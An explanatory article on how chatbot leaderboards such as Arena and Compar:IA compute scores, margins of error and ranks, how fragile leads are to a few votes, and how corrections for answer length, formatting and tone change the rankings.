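A single fit over all votes assumes that each model's strength stays fixed. Before the switch from Elo, Arena had pooled the votes for two versions of GPT-4. When it separated them, the March 2023 version had 1201 points and the June version 1152, which means the older one should win about 57% of battles between them. The pooled score had been wrong for both. At first, Arena wasn't sure the gap was real, because the voters might have changed and the retired March version hadn't been compared with the newer models. It brought the March version back, and after 1,000 new votes that version was still doing well. Companies can change a model on their own servers without telling anyone, so leaderboard operators should list dated versions separately where they can.

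The formula also assumes that one number can describe a model's quality. Suppose that A beats B 60–40, B beats C 60–40, and C beats A 60–40. Each model has won half of its battles, so all three get the same score. The formula then predicts a 50–50 split for every pair, which is wrong by ten percentage points each time. Collecting more votes won't correct this error.

In such a case the scores depend on how many votes each pair gets. If A and B have 300 votes between them, still split 60–40, and the other pairs have 100 each, A ends up about 40 points above B, with C halfway between, even though none of the models has improved. Arena gives less weight to votes from common pairs, which would restore the three-way tie. According to Arena, this weighting also widens the margins of error.

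LMSYS argued that even if real votes don't follow the formula exactly, the fit still finds the strengths that come closest to the real win rates, and a standard correction keeps the margins of error valid. This justifies using the score as a summary, but the prediction for a particular pair can still be wrong. Ameli and colleagues relaxed the assumption by letting the same gap in strength produce different win rates for different pairs. For Bradley-Terry with ties as half-wins, this didn't improve predictions of held-back votes overall. It also couldn't represent the circular example, because the model with the higher strength is still the favourite in every battle.

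Finally, the votes must connect all the models. In the data that Ameli and colleagues used, voters had compared only 3,455 of the 8,256 possible pairs. That is enough if a chain of battles links every model to every other. If models A and B have faced only each other, and C and D have faced only each other, the votes can't show whether C is stronger than A. Retired models can provide useful links, and Arena keeps their battles in the calculation after removing the models from the table.

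Links between models aren't enough to give every model a finite score if all the wins across them go one way. A newcomer that has won all ten of its battles has no finite best-fitting strength, because a higher value always makes ten wins out of ten more probable. Angelopoulos and colleagues add a penalty for large strengths, which guarantees finite scores. The penalty also produces scores for groups of models with no battles between them, but the gap between those groups then comes from the penalty, not from votes. An operator should therefore check that the battles link all the models before publishing the scores.

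## Judging whether one model is ahead of another

In late November 2026, Gemini 4 Carbon led Arena's text table by seven points, with a margin of error of ten points on its own score. That margin measures luck but not the effects of who voted and what they asked, so judging whether Carbon is really ahead means allowing for all three.

### What the margin of error covers

The margin of error gives a confidence interval, a range around the score. Carbon's runs from 1517 to 1537. If Arena repeatedly collected the same number of votes from the same kind of visitors and calculated a 95% interval each time, about 95% of those intervals would contain the score Carbon would reach with unlimited votes.

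Arena originally found its intervals by bootstrapping. It drew a new set of votes at random from the real ones, allowing repeats, recalculated the scores, and did this many times to see how much they varied. In July 2025 Arena switched to a formula that gives almost the same intervals with far less computing. An operator can get a rough figure by hand. For a model with N votes against evenly matched opponents,

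margin ≈ 1.96 × 173.7 × 2/√N ≈ 680/√N

where 1.96 sets the 95% level, 173.7 converts strengths to points, and 2/√N is the typical error in a strength estimated from N such battles. For Carbon's 4,255 votes this gives ten points, the same as the published margin. For the 84,109 votes on Claude Opus 4.6 it gives 2.3, slightly less than the published three, partly because the shortcut treats the opponents' scores as exact. Halving the margin takes four times as many votes.

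These calculations assume that votes are independent draws from one unchanging population, but Arena's votes aren't independent and the population changes. A few heavy users cast many of the votes, and ten votes from one person carry less information than ten from different people. When Arena began counting votes from interrupted chats, the extra votes narrowed the intervals but also shifted the mix of prompts, so the scores no longer measured quite the same thing. Since September 2025, Arena has marked the scores of models tested anonymously before release as "preliminary" until enough new votes arrive.

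Even if every assumption held, about 21 of the 427 intervals on the text table would miss the true score. The leader's score is especially likely to be too high, because a model is more likely to reach first place when luck has helped it. The intervals also don't account for biases that voters share. If voters all favour longer answers, collecting more votes measures that preference more precisely but doesn't remove it from the scores.

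### How many votes it takes

An 18-point lead means an expected win rate of 52.6%. If voters cast n decisive votes between the two models, the 95% margin on the win rate is about

1.96 × √(0.5 × 0.5/n) = 0.98/√n

To rule out an even match, the margin of error has to be smaller than the 2.6-point edge, which requires about (0.98/0.0259)², or roughly 1,400, decisive votes. *Who Defines "Best"?* (Jung, Lee and colleagues, 2026) analysed 135,634 Arena votes from 2025, and 27.5% of them named no winner. At that rate, getting 1,400 decisive votes would take nearly 2,000 battles.

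Even 1,400 votes may be too few, because they are enough only if the observed win rate is at least 52.6%. The observed rate will fall below that about half the time, and the interval will then include 50%. An operator who wants an 80% chance of detecting the lead needs about twice as many votes.

| Lead in points | Decisive votes for the interval to just exclude an even match | Decisive votes for an 80% chance of excluding it |
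|---|---|---|
| 7 | 9,500 | 19,300 |
| 18 | 1,400 | 2,900 |
| 50 | 180 | 380 |
| 100 | 45 | 100 |

These figures are for votes between the two models themselves. Most of the evidence on Arena comes indirectly, from opponents the two models share, and this method takes more votes because each model's score has its own error. Telling apart two models that are 18 points apart this way takes about 2,900 votes for each model, or four times as many in total as a direct comparison. But the same votes also help rank every other model in the table, so an operator rarely has reason to arrange thousands of direct battles unless it is especially interested in one pair.

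### From intervals to ranks

In November 2025 LMArena began publishing two kinds of rank. The raw rank is simply a model's position when the scores are sorted. The rank spread gives the best and worst positions that the intervals allow:

best rank = 1 + the number of models whose whole interval lies above this model's interval

worst rank = 1 + the number of models whose interval reaches above the bottom of this model's interval

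None of the six models in the November 2026 table near the start of this article has an interval wholly above Carbon's, so Carbon's best rank is first. Argon, Neon and Muse Wonder all have intervals that reach above 1517, so Carbon's worst rank is fourth.

Previously the site published only the best rank, which favoured models with uncertain scores. For example, a newcomer with a score of 1500 and a margin of 25 would have ranked joint first, because its interval reaches 1525 and no other model's interval lies entirely above that. Claude Opus 5.5 would have ranked third, despite its higher score of 1507, because its margin is only six. Under the new method, the newcomer gets a low raw rank and a very wide spread.

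LMArena calls two models tied if their rank spreads overlap, but the spreads can overlap even when one model is clearly ahead. Carbon's spread is first to fourth and the spread for Opus 5.5 starts at third, so they count as tied. Yet the whole score interval for Opus 5.5, from 1501 to 1513, lies below Carbon's. Their rank spreads overlap only because other models have score intervals that overlap both of theirs.

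Overlapping intervals don't prove a tie either. If the errors in two scores are independent, the margin on the difference between the scores is the square root of the sum of their squared margins. Argon has 1520 ±5 and Muse Wonder 1512 ±6, so their intervals overlap, but the margin on their difference is about 7.8 points and Argon leads by eight. That lead is just enough to separate them, but the published figures are rounded and a lead this close to the margin shouldn't persuade anyone. When choosing between two particular models, it's better to calculate the margin on the difference than to compare ranks.

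### When two votes decide first place

In *Dropping Just a Handful of Preferences Can Change Top Large Language Model Rankings* (2025), Huang, Shen and colleagues, from MIT and IBM, looked for the smallest set of votes whose removal would change the order of the models. This test differs from bootstrapping, which measures how scores vary when votes change at random.

Trying every possible set of votes would take far too long, so the method fits the scores once and uses calculus to estimate how much each vote contributes to the gap between two models. It removes the votes that do most to keep the leader ahead, recalculates the scores exactly and checks whether the order has changed. The votes with the largest effect are usually upsets, such as a strong model's loss to a weak one, because the scores must change most to fit them. Checking about 50,000 votes took less than three minutes on a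 personal computer. Every reversal the method reports is real because the scores are recalculated exactly, but it can miss some, since a group of votes may change the order together even when none of them stands out alone.

In a public set of 57,477 Arena votes, removing two (0.003%) changed the leader. Both were losses by GPT-4-0125-preview, one to Vicuna-13B on a request about packaging Python code and one to StripedHyena-Nous-7B on ideas for C++ projects. Without them, it overtook GPT-4-1106-preview, another version of the same model. Huang and colleagues asked GPT-5.1 to compare the answers, and it preferred GPT-4-0125-preview's both times. The voters may have been careless or had unusual tastes. But the fit uses only the models' names and the result of each vote, so removing any other losses to the same two opponents would have had the same effect.

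The researchers ran the test on other data too:

| Votes or games | Number removed to change the leader | Share of total |
|---|---|---|
| Arena, text | 2 of 57,477 | 0.003% |
| NBA basketball | 17 of 109,892 | 0.016% |
| Arena, images as input | 28 of 29,845 | 0.09% |
| Arena, web development | 18 of 10,501 | 0.17% |
| Arena, search | 61 of 24,469 | 0.25% |
| MT-bench, expert judges | 92 of 3,355 | 2.7% |

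Huang and colleagues suggested that MT-bench was more robust than Arena because of its 80 carefully written questions and its expert judges. That may be right, but MT-bench also included only six models, which were probably further apart than the leaders on Arena. That could also explain the difference, and the comparison can't separate the two explanations.

The two-vote result has more to do with how close the two models were than with the voting. For a model with several thousand battles, removing one such loss raises the score by a fraction of a point, so the two versions of GPT-4 must have been almost exactly level, and the right conclusion is that neither was ahead. When the researchers removed votes at random instead, the leader kept its place in 77 of 100 trials with 1% of votes gone, and in 97% of trials with 0.1% gone. Changing the leader took 38 removals after they excluded the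 closest rival from the data, and 63 after they excluded four rivals.

Large leads are much harder to erase by deleting votes. Suppose two models have met in 1,000 decisive battles and nothing else affects their scores. A 100-point lead means about 640 wins to 360, so it would take deleting about 280 of the leader's wins to tie the scores. An 18-point lead would take about 52 deletions, and a one-point lead about three.

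Taking the intervals into account reduces the problem but doesn't remove it. Huang and colleagues found that removing 29 votes changed which models shared first place under Arena's old interval rule. This is a weak test, since a model can join the leading group when the end of its interval moves only slightly. Oyarhoseini, Lin and Karimi (2026) used a stricter test in *A Unified Perturbation Framework for Analyzing Leaderboard Stability and Manipulation*. They chose two neighbouring models in each ranking and counted a change only if the lower one ended up ahead with its whole interval above the other's. This took on average 13 times as many altered votes as reversing their order alone. Several rankings still changed when no more than 5% of the votes were altered, which was the limit they set.

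An operator can run the same check before announcing a new leader, and call the result a tie if the lead depends on a handful of votes. People who want to rig a ranking can also use it to find which votes would move a model furthest.

### One score for voters who disagree

A score is an average over voters, so it can put a model first that most of them would not choose. Siththaranjan and colleagues (2023) showed in *Distributional Preference Learning* that when the data leaves out something that affects the votes, such as what kind of person is voting, Bradley-Terry aggregates people's preferences like a voting rule called the Borda count. If every pair of models meets equally often, this means ordering the models by their average win rate against all the others. The paper is about training models on votes, but Arena uses the same Bradley-Terry formula.

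Suppose 60% of voters rank three models in the order A, B, C, and the other 40% rank them B, C, A. Each cell below gives the win rate of the model in that row.

| | Against A | Against B | Against C | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | – | 60% | 60% | 60% |
| B | 40% | – | 100% | 70% |
| C | 40% | 0% | – | 20% |

Model A beats both B and C 60–40, but B ranks first because every voter prefers it to C. With equal numbers of votes on each pair, the Bradley-Terry fit puts B about 53 points above A, which predicts that B will win 58% of their battles, though it actually wins 40%. If the operator removed C from the calculation, A would lead B by 70 points. The order of A and B therefore depends on whether C is included, even though no voter ranks C first.

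*Open Problems in Differentiable Social Choice*, a 2026 survey of voting theory in machine learning, lists this as a known failure of the Borda count, which can pass over an option that beats every other one head-to-head. Still, a company that has to give everyone the same assistant might reasonably prefer B, because no voter ranks it last, while 40% rank A last. A person choosing for herself would do better to find out which group she belongs to.

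Votes also don't measure how much people care. Siththaranjan and colleagues give the example of low-income students who badly need information about Pell Grants, which are US government grants for college. Suppose 80% of students slightly prefer an answer without this information, by one unit of benefit, while the other 20% gain ten units from including it. Including it gives an average benefit of 2 units per student, against 0.8 for leaving it out, but it loses the vote 80–20. The Borda count in effect replaces an answer's value with the share of alternatives it beats. If values follow a bell curve, improving an answer from average to one standard deviation above average raises that share from 50% to 84%, while an equal improvement from two to three standard deviations above average raises it only from 97.7% to 99.9%.

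Some evidence suggests that real voters disagree systematically. Gu, Jeong and colleagues (2026), in *How Profession Shapes LLM Usage*, examined more than 100,000 battles on Scale AI's ranking and found that people's professions affected which models they preferred, as well as what they asked. Averages can conceal such differences. Jung and colleagues found 81 decisive Arena battles on disputed political or historical questions in which only one of the answers took a side. That answer won 54% of the time, with an interval from 44% to 65%. Voters may not have cared whether an answer took a side, or those who agreed with the side taken may have voted for that answer while the rest voted against it.

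### How the mix of prompts changes the order

The hidden difference can be in the prompts rather than the people. Suppose model A wins 60% of coding battles against model B but only 45% of other battles. If 30% of prompts are about coding, A wins 49.5% overall and trails B. If the coding share rises to 40%, A wins 51% and leads, even though neither model has changed.

About 30% of the prompts that Jung and colleagues analysed were about programming and software. They used language models to sort the prompts into 53 categories, refined the groupings by hand, and ranked the 53 models by win rate within each category. They compared each category's ranking with the overall ranking using a rank correlation, which is 1 when two rankings are identical and about 0 when they are unrelated. The correlation was over 0.93 for home maintenance but only 0.60 for data processing and analysis. None of the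 eight Claude models was in the top 20 overall, but three were in the top five for data processing. Minimax-m1 ranked 19th overall but first in mathematics, where it had 138 wins and 30 losses.

Some large jumps in small categories happen by luck, and plain win rates don't account for the strength of opponents. The result for minimax-m1 is much too lopsided to be plausibly due to luck. The evidence for the Claude models is less secure, since it depends on a position in one category that was picked out because it looked unusual.

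Some prompts hardly test the models. More than 1,000 consisted only of a greeting such as "hi there", and voters still picked a winner in 79% of those battles. Jung and colleagues treat these choices as arbitrary, although a voter could sincerely prefer a friendlier greeting. Another 205 prompts asked how many times the letter r appears in "strawberry", a well-known trick question for chatbots. In July 2025 Arena tightened its limits on repeated prompts. It now keeps only some of the votes on the most common 0.5% of prompts, which removes around 10% of all votes.

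Arena handles the mix of prompts mainly by publishing separate tables. According to LMArena's *Re-introducing Vision Arena Categories*, a category table is calculated the same way as the overall one but uses only the conversations in that category, and a prompt can belong to several categories or none. In November 2025 the company added eight tables for occupational fields, including medicine, law and finance. It also added Arena Expert, a table for expert-level prompts, which demand specialised reasoning. The older "hard" category covers about a third of all prompts.

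Arena claims that expert prompts separate models more sharply, and *Studying the Frontier* (LMArena, 2025), which compared 139 models on general and expert prompts, repeats the claim. But the expert table uses only 5.5% of the votes, so its margins of error are about 4.3 times as wide. A model with a margin of six points overall would have one of about 26 points on the expert table. Two models 20 points apart overall would need to be about 85 points apart on expert prompts to be equally distinguishable.

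In February 2026, Arena also released Max, a router that chooses a model for each prompt so that the user doesn't need to consult a table. Max draws on more than five million votes.

Jung and colleagues let users build their own ranking instead. In their tool, a user selects categories of prompts, gives each a weight, reads sample prompts to check that they resemble the user's own work, and sees the models reordered. A company that makes a tutoring app for teenagers could leave out programming and give extra weight to clear explanations. Ten people experienced with AI models tried the tool in 45-minute sessions, and the researchers concluded that it helped them read rankings more critically. The study didn't test whether they then chose better models.

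Users of such a tool should choose the weights before looking at the ranking, because someone who already favours a model can probably find weights across the 53 categories that put it near the top. Giving a small category a heavy weight also makes the result less certain, since that category has a wide margin of error. The weights change only which prompts count, so the tutoring company would still be relying on the judgement of people who visit a website to compare chatbots, few of whom are likely to be its students.

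## Measuring and correcting the effect of style

Arena adjusts its scores for the length and formatting of answers, a correction known as style control. LMSYS's *Does style matter?* (2024) introduced it after people asked why GPT-4o-mini, a small OpenAI model, ranked so high and Anthropic's Claude models ranked so low. LMSYS thought style was part of the reason and wanted to show how the models would rank without its effect.

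### How style control works

The method first counts the tokens (words and pieces of words), headings, list items and pieces of bold text in both answers of every battle. A program can count the formatting because models mark it with symbols in a notation called Markdown, such as two asterisks on each side of a bold word.

For each feature, the two counts give a relative difference:

(count in A − count in B) / (count in A + count in B)

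Dividing by the sum expresses the difference as a proportion of the total. A difference of 20 tokens becomes 0.02 for answers of 500 and 520 tokens, but 0.33 for answers of 20 and 40 tokens, where one is twice as long as the other. LMSYS then rescales each feature so that one unit is one standard deviation, a measure of how much the feature varies from battle to battle.

The four rescaled differences become extra columns in the Bradley-Terry regression, just like Arena's corrections for the left-hand answer and for models from the same company. The chance that A wins is now

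P(A beats B) = s(a − b + g₁z₁ + g₂z₂ + g₃z₃ + g₄z₄)

where s is the logistic function, a and b are the models' strengths, z₁ to z₄ are the style differences and g₁ to g₄ are the style coefficients. The regression estimates the strengths and the coefficients together. When two answers have the same length and formatting, every z is zero and only the strengths matter.

The regression can separate the effect of length from a model's quality mainly because the length of each model's answers varies. Suppose A usually writes more than B, and wins most often on the prompts where its answer is unusually long. The regression then attributes some of A's wins to length. If A always wrote exactly twice as much as B and neither was compared with any other model, the votes couldn't show whether A won because of length or quality.

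LMSYS fitted the formula with all four features, with formatting only and with length only:

| Feature | All four | Formatting only | Length only |
|---|---|---|---|
| Length | 0.249 | – | 0.267 |
| Lists | 0.031 | 0.111 | – |
| Headings | 0.024 | 0.044 | – |
| Bold type | 0.019 | 0.056 | – |

Length has by far the largest coefficient. If two models are equally strong and equally formatted, but A's answer is one standard deviation longer, A's chance of winning is

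1 / (1 + e^−0.249) ≈ 56.2%

which is the same as a 43-point lead. LMSYS's post doesn't give the size of the standard deviation. If it were a third, an answer would need to be twice as long as its rival to get this advantage. One standard deviation more lists, headings or bold type adds less than one percentage point each. The list coefficient more than triples when length is left out, presumably because long answers contain more lists, so the separate coefficients are less trustworthy than their combined effect.

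Suppose model A wins 60% of its votes against model B, a lead of 70 points, and A's answers are typically one standard deviation longer. Style control attributes about 43 of those points to length and leaves A about 27 points ahead, which corresponds to a win rate of 54%. That is an estimate of how often A would win if both answers had the same style. Voters will still choose A 60% of the time, because they compare the real answers, which usually differ in style.

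*RSI Arena* (Huang, Wang and colleagues, 2026) reports that Arena has shown scores corrected for style by default since May 2025. The November 2026 scores are therefore presumably corrected too. If so, the win rates calculated from them apply to answers of equal length and formatting.

### Which models rose and fell

These are some of the ranks from August 2024, before and after the correction:

| Model | Developer | All prompts | Hard prompts |
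|---|---|---|---|
| ChatGPT-4o-latest | OpenAI | 1 → 1 | 1 → 1 |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | Anthropic | 6 → 4 | 2 → 1 |
| Llama 3.1 405B | Meta | 6 → 6 | 4 → 3 |
| GPT-4o-mini | OpenAI | 6 → 11 | 4 → 11 |
| Grok-2-mini | xAI | 6 → 18 | 5 → 13 |
| Claude 3 Opus | Anthropic | 16 → 10 | 14 → 7 |

After the style correction, the models people had complained about moved in the expected direction, and the leader stayed first. LMSYS wrote that Llama 3.1 405B rose substantially, but its rank barely changed. At the time, Arena ranked each model by counting only the models that were clearly ahead of it, so a small change in score could move a model several places.

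How far a model moves in the ranking depends on the style of its answers. Correcting only for length raised Claude 3 Opus from 16th to 14th, while correcting only for formatting raised it to eighth. Its plain formatting seems to have lowered its rank more than its short answers did, although correcting only for formatting also removes part of the effect of length.

### Tone, emoji, waiting time and search

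In April 2025 Arena extended the method to tone in *Does Sentiment Matter Too?*, by Chen, Chiang and colleagues. They counted emoji and used a Google model to label each chatbot's tone on a five-step scale from very negative to very positive. Grok 3 and an experimental version of Llama 4 Maverick fell when the correction included tone, and Claude 3.7 rose.

Length still had the largest coefficient, at 0.238. The coefficient was 0.029 for a very positive tone, −0.026 for a neutral one and −0.043 for a negative one. For emoji it was −0.004, so adding emoji brought no advantage once tone and formatting were equal. Any preference for cheerful answers therefore seems to have come more from their wording than from emoji.

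The effect looks much larger in the plain win rates, which don't account for which model wrote an answer or how long it was. Very positive answers beat neutral ones 64% of the time and negative ones 78% of the time, but some of the gap may exist because the better models also wrote more cheerful answers. Very negative answers beat neutral ones 54% of the time, probably because some users had asked the chatbot to insult them.

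Chen, Chiang and colleagues planned to offer this correction across Arena's categories. But when Huang, Wang and colleagues copied Arena's method in 2026, they used only the original four features, so tone probably still affects the default score.

Scale AI corrects its Showdown ranking for length, Markdown and loading time. On Showdown, the left-hand answer won 67% of the time when it was 2,000 tokens longer than the right-hand one and 20% of the time when it was 2,000 tokens shorter. Correcting for length alone moved Gemini 2.5 Pro from first to fourth and Gemini 2.5 Flash from fifth to tenth.

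Surprisingly, voters preferred answers that took longer to load. Scale AI suggests that people take a long wait as a sign of careful thought, but acknowledges that an unmeasured factor could be responsible. For example, some models work through a problem before they answer, and taking longer may improve their answers. If so, correcting for loading time would also remove credit for better answers. The version of Claude Opus 4.1 that thinks before answering fell from second to seventh with this correction alone, and to third with all three corrections.

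Style also works differently in answers that draw on a web search. Arena noticed this in August 2025 and set its search table to plain Bradley-Terry scores while it studied the difference, which it did not describe. A longer search answer may report more sources. *MedArena* (2026), a ranking based on clinicians' votes, counts whether an answer contains citations as a fifth style feature. That choice is debatable because a citation lets a clinician check the claim.

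### What newer votes show

Liu (2026) used 98,000 Arena battles to test how well style alone predicts the winner. He measured eleven features, including word count, bold type, paragraphs and hedging, and fitted a regression without any information about which models were competing or what the answers meant. The regression gave a randomly chosen win a higher predicted chance of winning than a randomly chosen loss 65.6% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing.

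Better models might also write longer answers, so Liu repeated the test on pairs of models whose overall win rates were within five percentage points of each other. Predictions based on style still scored 58.5%, compared with 53% for predictions based on which models were competing. He concluded that formatting decides the winner among the best models.

That goes too far. A score of 58.5% isn't much better than guessing, and two models with the same overall strength rarely give equally good answers to the same prompt. One answer may be both longer and better because it covers a point the other missed. Length also mattered much less in these close contests, where the weight of word count was 76% lower than in the full data.

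The most thorough recent study is *What Wins a Vote?* (Zilinskas, Farzana and Benavent, 2026), which analysed 137,293 decisive votes on French conversations from Compar:IA, a chatbot ranking run by the French government. Zilinskas works for Compar:IA. The study measured each answer as it stood when the user voted, which matters because 11% of the conversations continued afterwards.

When the regression included only formatting, one standard deviation more bold type raised the odds of winning by 19%. Between equal models, that would raise the chance of winning from 50% to 54%. Adding length and several measures of language to the regression reduced the 19% to 11%. The effect of lists fell from 7% to 2%, too little to distinguish from zero. Length itself raised the odds by 8%. These figures aren't directly comparable with Arena's coefficients, because the French study used plain differences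 between the answers instead of relative ones.

The full correction moved 36 of 116 models by at least ten places. Compar:IA's public ranking corrects only for length and formatting. In July 2026, that correction moved GPT-5.3 from 47th to first and Mistral Medium 2508 from second to 28th. Whether an operator applies a correction can therefore affect a model's rank more than months of progress in the models.

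If style control removed only bias, corrected rankings should agree better with tests with known answers. Zilinskas and colleagues found no sign of this. Across the 38 models they could match, the raw ranking had a rank correlation of 0.72 with the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines many benchmarks. Correcting for formatting lowered the correlation to 0.70, and the full correction lowered it to 0.64. The formatting correction reduced agreement with all seven benchmark measures they tried, though each difference was within the margin of error. This weakens the claim that a corrected ranking is closer to a model's real ability, but it doesn't show that the raw ranking is right, because benchmarks test only part of what people want from a chatbot.

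### When a longer answer is a better one

LMSYS warned from the start that length could correlate with quality. On a reasoning question, for example, a model that works through the steps writes more and is more likely to be right. A regression that measures only the number of tokens will attribute the benefit of those steps to style and lower the model's score.

The French votes suggest that this happens. One standard deviation of extra length raised the odds of winning by 45% among the shorter answers, but by only 6% among the longer ones. We'd expect this difference if voters were rejecting incomplete answers rather than rewarding length for its own sake. Part of it could be arithmetic, since a hundred extra words lengthen a short answer proportionally more than a long one.

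In *RSI Arena*, ten AI agents each trained a chatbot from the same starting model, and visitors to a conference and a website compared the results with one another and with NVIDIA's own version. The longer answer won 72% of decisive votes. Controlling for style reduced NVIDIA's lead over the best agent-trained model, trained by GPT-6 Astra, from 21 points (1,182 to 1,161) to one point (1,095 to 1,094).

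Yet NVIDIA's model also scored higher on ten of the twelve benchmarks used to compare them. In a later round of voting, after Astra had trained its model further, the two met in 65 battles, of which NVIDIA's model won 39 and lost 18. Their corrected scores were again level. Since NVIDIA's model did better in both the votes and the benchmarks, the correction probably removed some credit for real quality along with the effect of style. The first round's scores are based on only 795 votes, so this evidence is suggestive at best.

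The correction also helped the weakest model, a chatbot trained by DeepSeek V4.1 Flash. Its replies were very short, a fifth of them under 150 characters, and style control raised its score by 91 points, though it still finished last. Some of those replies may have been good because they were concise, but a user who wanted an explanation and got one sentence had good reason to vote for the other answer. In such cases the correction restored points that the model deserved to lose.

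The separate coefficients were also unstable in the small sample. In the first round, lists had the largest coefficient, 0.294, and length had 0.169. In the second, the coefficient for length rose to 0.394 and the one for bold type fell from 0.223 to about zero. An operator with around a thousand votes shouldn't conclude much from any single coefficient.

### Is clear formatting worth a vote?

The best argument against treating formatting as a bias is that it can help the reader. Someone installing software needs to see where each step ends, and a numbered list makes this easier than a paragraph. Zilinskas and colleagues cite a 2018 review of 103 studies, with 12,201 participants, which found that headings, emphasis and similar cues help people remember and apply what they read. Those participants were learning from teaching materials rather than choosing between chatbots, but people reading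 a chatbot's answer probably benefit in a similar way.

Voters also seem to reward some kinds of formatting where they are useful. In the French data, code blocks, which set program code apart from ordinary text, raised the odds of winning by 13% on coding requests and lowered them by 6% on writing requests. A general preference for elaborate-looking answers should have raised the odds on both. These figures are rough because the study sorted the requests with an untested keyword method.

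One reason to correct rankings for formatting is that users can easily change it. Scale AI found that OpenAI's o3 and o4-mini often returned plain text when a program called them directly, and it showed that text to voters unchanged. Correcting for Markdown alone raised o3 from ninth to fifth. A company that builds an app on o3 can add one line of instructions asking for headings and lists, and the content of the answers will be much the same. For that company, the raw rank penalises o3 for a problem that is easy to fix.

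The same argument is much weaker for length. Asking a terse model to write twice as much may produce the missing explanation or just padding. It therefore makes more sense to correct for formatting than for length, although length has the larger coefficient in Arena's formula and so accounts for most of the correction. An operator could publish a score corrected only for formatting, as LMSYS did in its 2024 tests.

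Whether to use the corrected score depends on how people will receive the answers. A company that shows a model's answers to customers unchanged should prefer the raw score, because its customers will also react to the style. If the answers will be read aloud over the telephone, bold type makes no difference, and the company should prefer a score corrected for it.

### Style that nobody counts

Style control can adjust only for features that someone measures. An answer can win votes by sounding confident, charming or sympathetic, and Arena's default method still counts these qualities as part of a model's strength. Tone comes up often enough to matter. *Feedback Forensics* (2025), a toolkit for measuring the personality of AI answers, found that friendliness was relevant to 36% of general Arena comparisons, compared with 71% for structured formatting.

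In the full regression on the French votes, variety in vocabulary, which Arena doesn't use as a feature, raised the odds of winning the most. An increase of one standard deviation raised them by 17%, more than for bold type or length. Varied vocabulary might be a matter of style, but a precise answer also uses more specific terms, so, as with length, it's unclear how much of the effect is due to style and how much to substance.

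*Abstract Priorities, Concrete Rewards* (2026) measured how much text features help explain people's ratings. Which model wrote an answer and where it appeared on the screen accounted for 19.5% of the variation in ratings within a conversation. Adding seven text features raised this to 22.6%, and adding five more that the survey hadn't asked people about raised it to 25.6%. Most of the variation remained unexplained. That part includes differences in quality and any aspects of style the researchers didn't measure.

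People also preferred longer answers more strongly when the prompt was long or the topic was controversial. In the French study, bold type raised an answer's odds of winning by 30% when people voted after a single question, but by 7% when they had asked more. Arena's formula uses one coefficient for length across all the battles in a table, so it corrects too much on some prompts and too little on others.

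### Changing only the style

All these regressions compare answers that differ in content as well as style. They show that answers with more bold type win more often, but a model might not win more votes by using more bold type. To find out, researchers have to change the style of an answer and keep everything else the same.

Wu and Aji, in *Style Over Substance*, gave judges machine-written answers with deliberate flaws. Because the researchers had chosen the flaws, they could see how much each one affected the judgments. The operators of a ranking could run a similar test on their own users by having a program strip the headings and bold type from an answer, then letting the user choose between the two versions. The wording would be identical, so any consistent preference would come from the formatting.

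A large platform could collect enough votes to run this experiment. If bold type has the effect estimated in the full French regression, voters would choose the bold version 52.6% of the time. Detecting an effect of that size with 80% probability takes about 2,900 decisive votes, the same number needed to detect an 18-point lead between two models. Length is harder to test because removing words usually removes information too. Researchers could pad an answer with repetition, but that would measure only how voters respond to padding.

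LMSYS said in 2024 that it hoped to run randomised trials of length and formatting. Two years later, Zilinskas and colleagues were still calling for such an experiment. Until someone runs one, they recommend publishing the raw and corrected rankings side by side, so that readers can see how much a model's rank depends on the correction.

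## Testing whether preferred answers are correct

Voters can choose a wrong answer because they have no way to check it, as when a parent asks about a dose of medicine. Other voters could check but don't, since looking up every claim in two answers takes much longer than reading them. People may also mistake a confident tone for knowledge. Style control adjusts for some of the features of presentation that win votes, but it can't show whether an answer is true. Researchers have to compare people's judgements with answers that someone has checked to find out how often voters miss errors.

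### Imitating ChatGPT's style

In early 2023 several groups tried to catch up with OpenAI's ChatGPT by training smaller, freely available models on its answers. One of these models was Vicuna, from LMSYS, which led Arena's first ranking. Its developers claimed it reached 90% of ChatGPT's quality. Gudibande, Wallace and colleagues built similar models to test such claims in *The False Promise of Imitating Proprietary LLMs* (2023).

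The researchers trained models to imitate ChatGPT on up to 150 million tokens of text, mostly conversations that people had with ChatGPT and posted online. Then 71 crowd workers compared the models' answers with ChatGPT's on 255 prompts, without knowing which was which. Three workers judged each pair, and the majority decided. The workers rated about 70% of the imitation models' answers as equal to ChatGPT's or better.

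The models' knowledge hadn't improved. The researchers measured it with Natural Questions, a benchmark of factual questions about the kind of thing Wikipedia covers, on which ChatGPT scored 31:

| Model size | Before training | After training on general ChatGPT conversations | After training on ChatGPT's answers to similar factual questions |
|---|---|---|---|
| 7 billion parameters | 17 | 10 | 22 |
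| 13 billion parameters | 20 | 15 | 27 |

Training on general conversations made the models worse at these questions, and only training on the same kind of question helped. The models did learn ChatGPT's style. Before training, a model wrote a list in 13% of the cases where ChatGPT did, and afterwards in 81%. The share of answers with an authoritative tone rose from 57% to 98%. When asked how two machine-learning methods differ, the best imitation model gave an overview, a list of differences and a summary, as ChatGPT did, but its explanation was completely wrong.

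Gudibande and colleagues concluded that crowd workers without expertise or much time are easily deceived by style. That is plausible, but they didn't check the facts in the 255 pairs of answers, so the study can't show how many errors the workers missed. Some of the high ratings were deserved, because the imitation models stayed on task, while the untrained models often failed to follow instructions at all.

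### Confident answers hide errors

Hosking, Blunsom and Bartolo (2023), in *Human Feedback is not Gold Standard*, told language models to respond either with authority or in a cautious, uncertain way. Crowd workers, who did not see these instructions, marked each answer for errors and were told to look facts up on Wikipedia or Google. The researchers then checked a sample of the answers themselves. The table shows the share of answers in which the crowd workers and the researchers each found a factual error, excluding refusals.

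| Tone the model was told to use | Crowd workers | Researchers |
|---|---|---|
| Cautious | 7.1% | 12.5% |
| No instruction | 4.3% | 20.3% |
| Authoritative | 2.2% | 24.6% |

The researchers found the most errors in the authoritative answers, but the workers found the fewest there. The workers reported more than half as many errors as the researchers in cautious answers, but only about a tenth as many in authoritative ones.

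The researchers checked only about 60 answers in each tone, so the difference between 20.3% and 24.6% is roughly two answers and may be luck. They also knew what they were looking for and could notice each answer's tone. But the gap between their results and the workers' is too large for either problem to explain. The cautious answers probably did contain fewer errors, since they were shorter and made fewer claims.

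In a separate experiment on 900 answers, one group of workers scored overall quality from 1 to 5 and another marked ten kinds of error. Refusing a reasonable request lowered the score most, and factual errors lowered it much less. People may still care a lot about accuracy. Workers agreed with one another less about factual errors than about any other kind, and a regression underestimates the effect of anything measured badly. The workers who scored quality might also have penalised factual errors heavily if they had noticed them.

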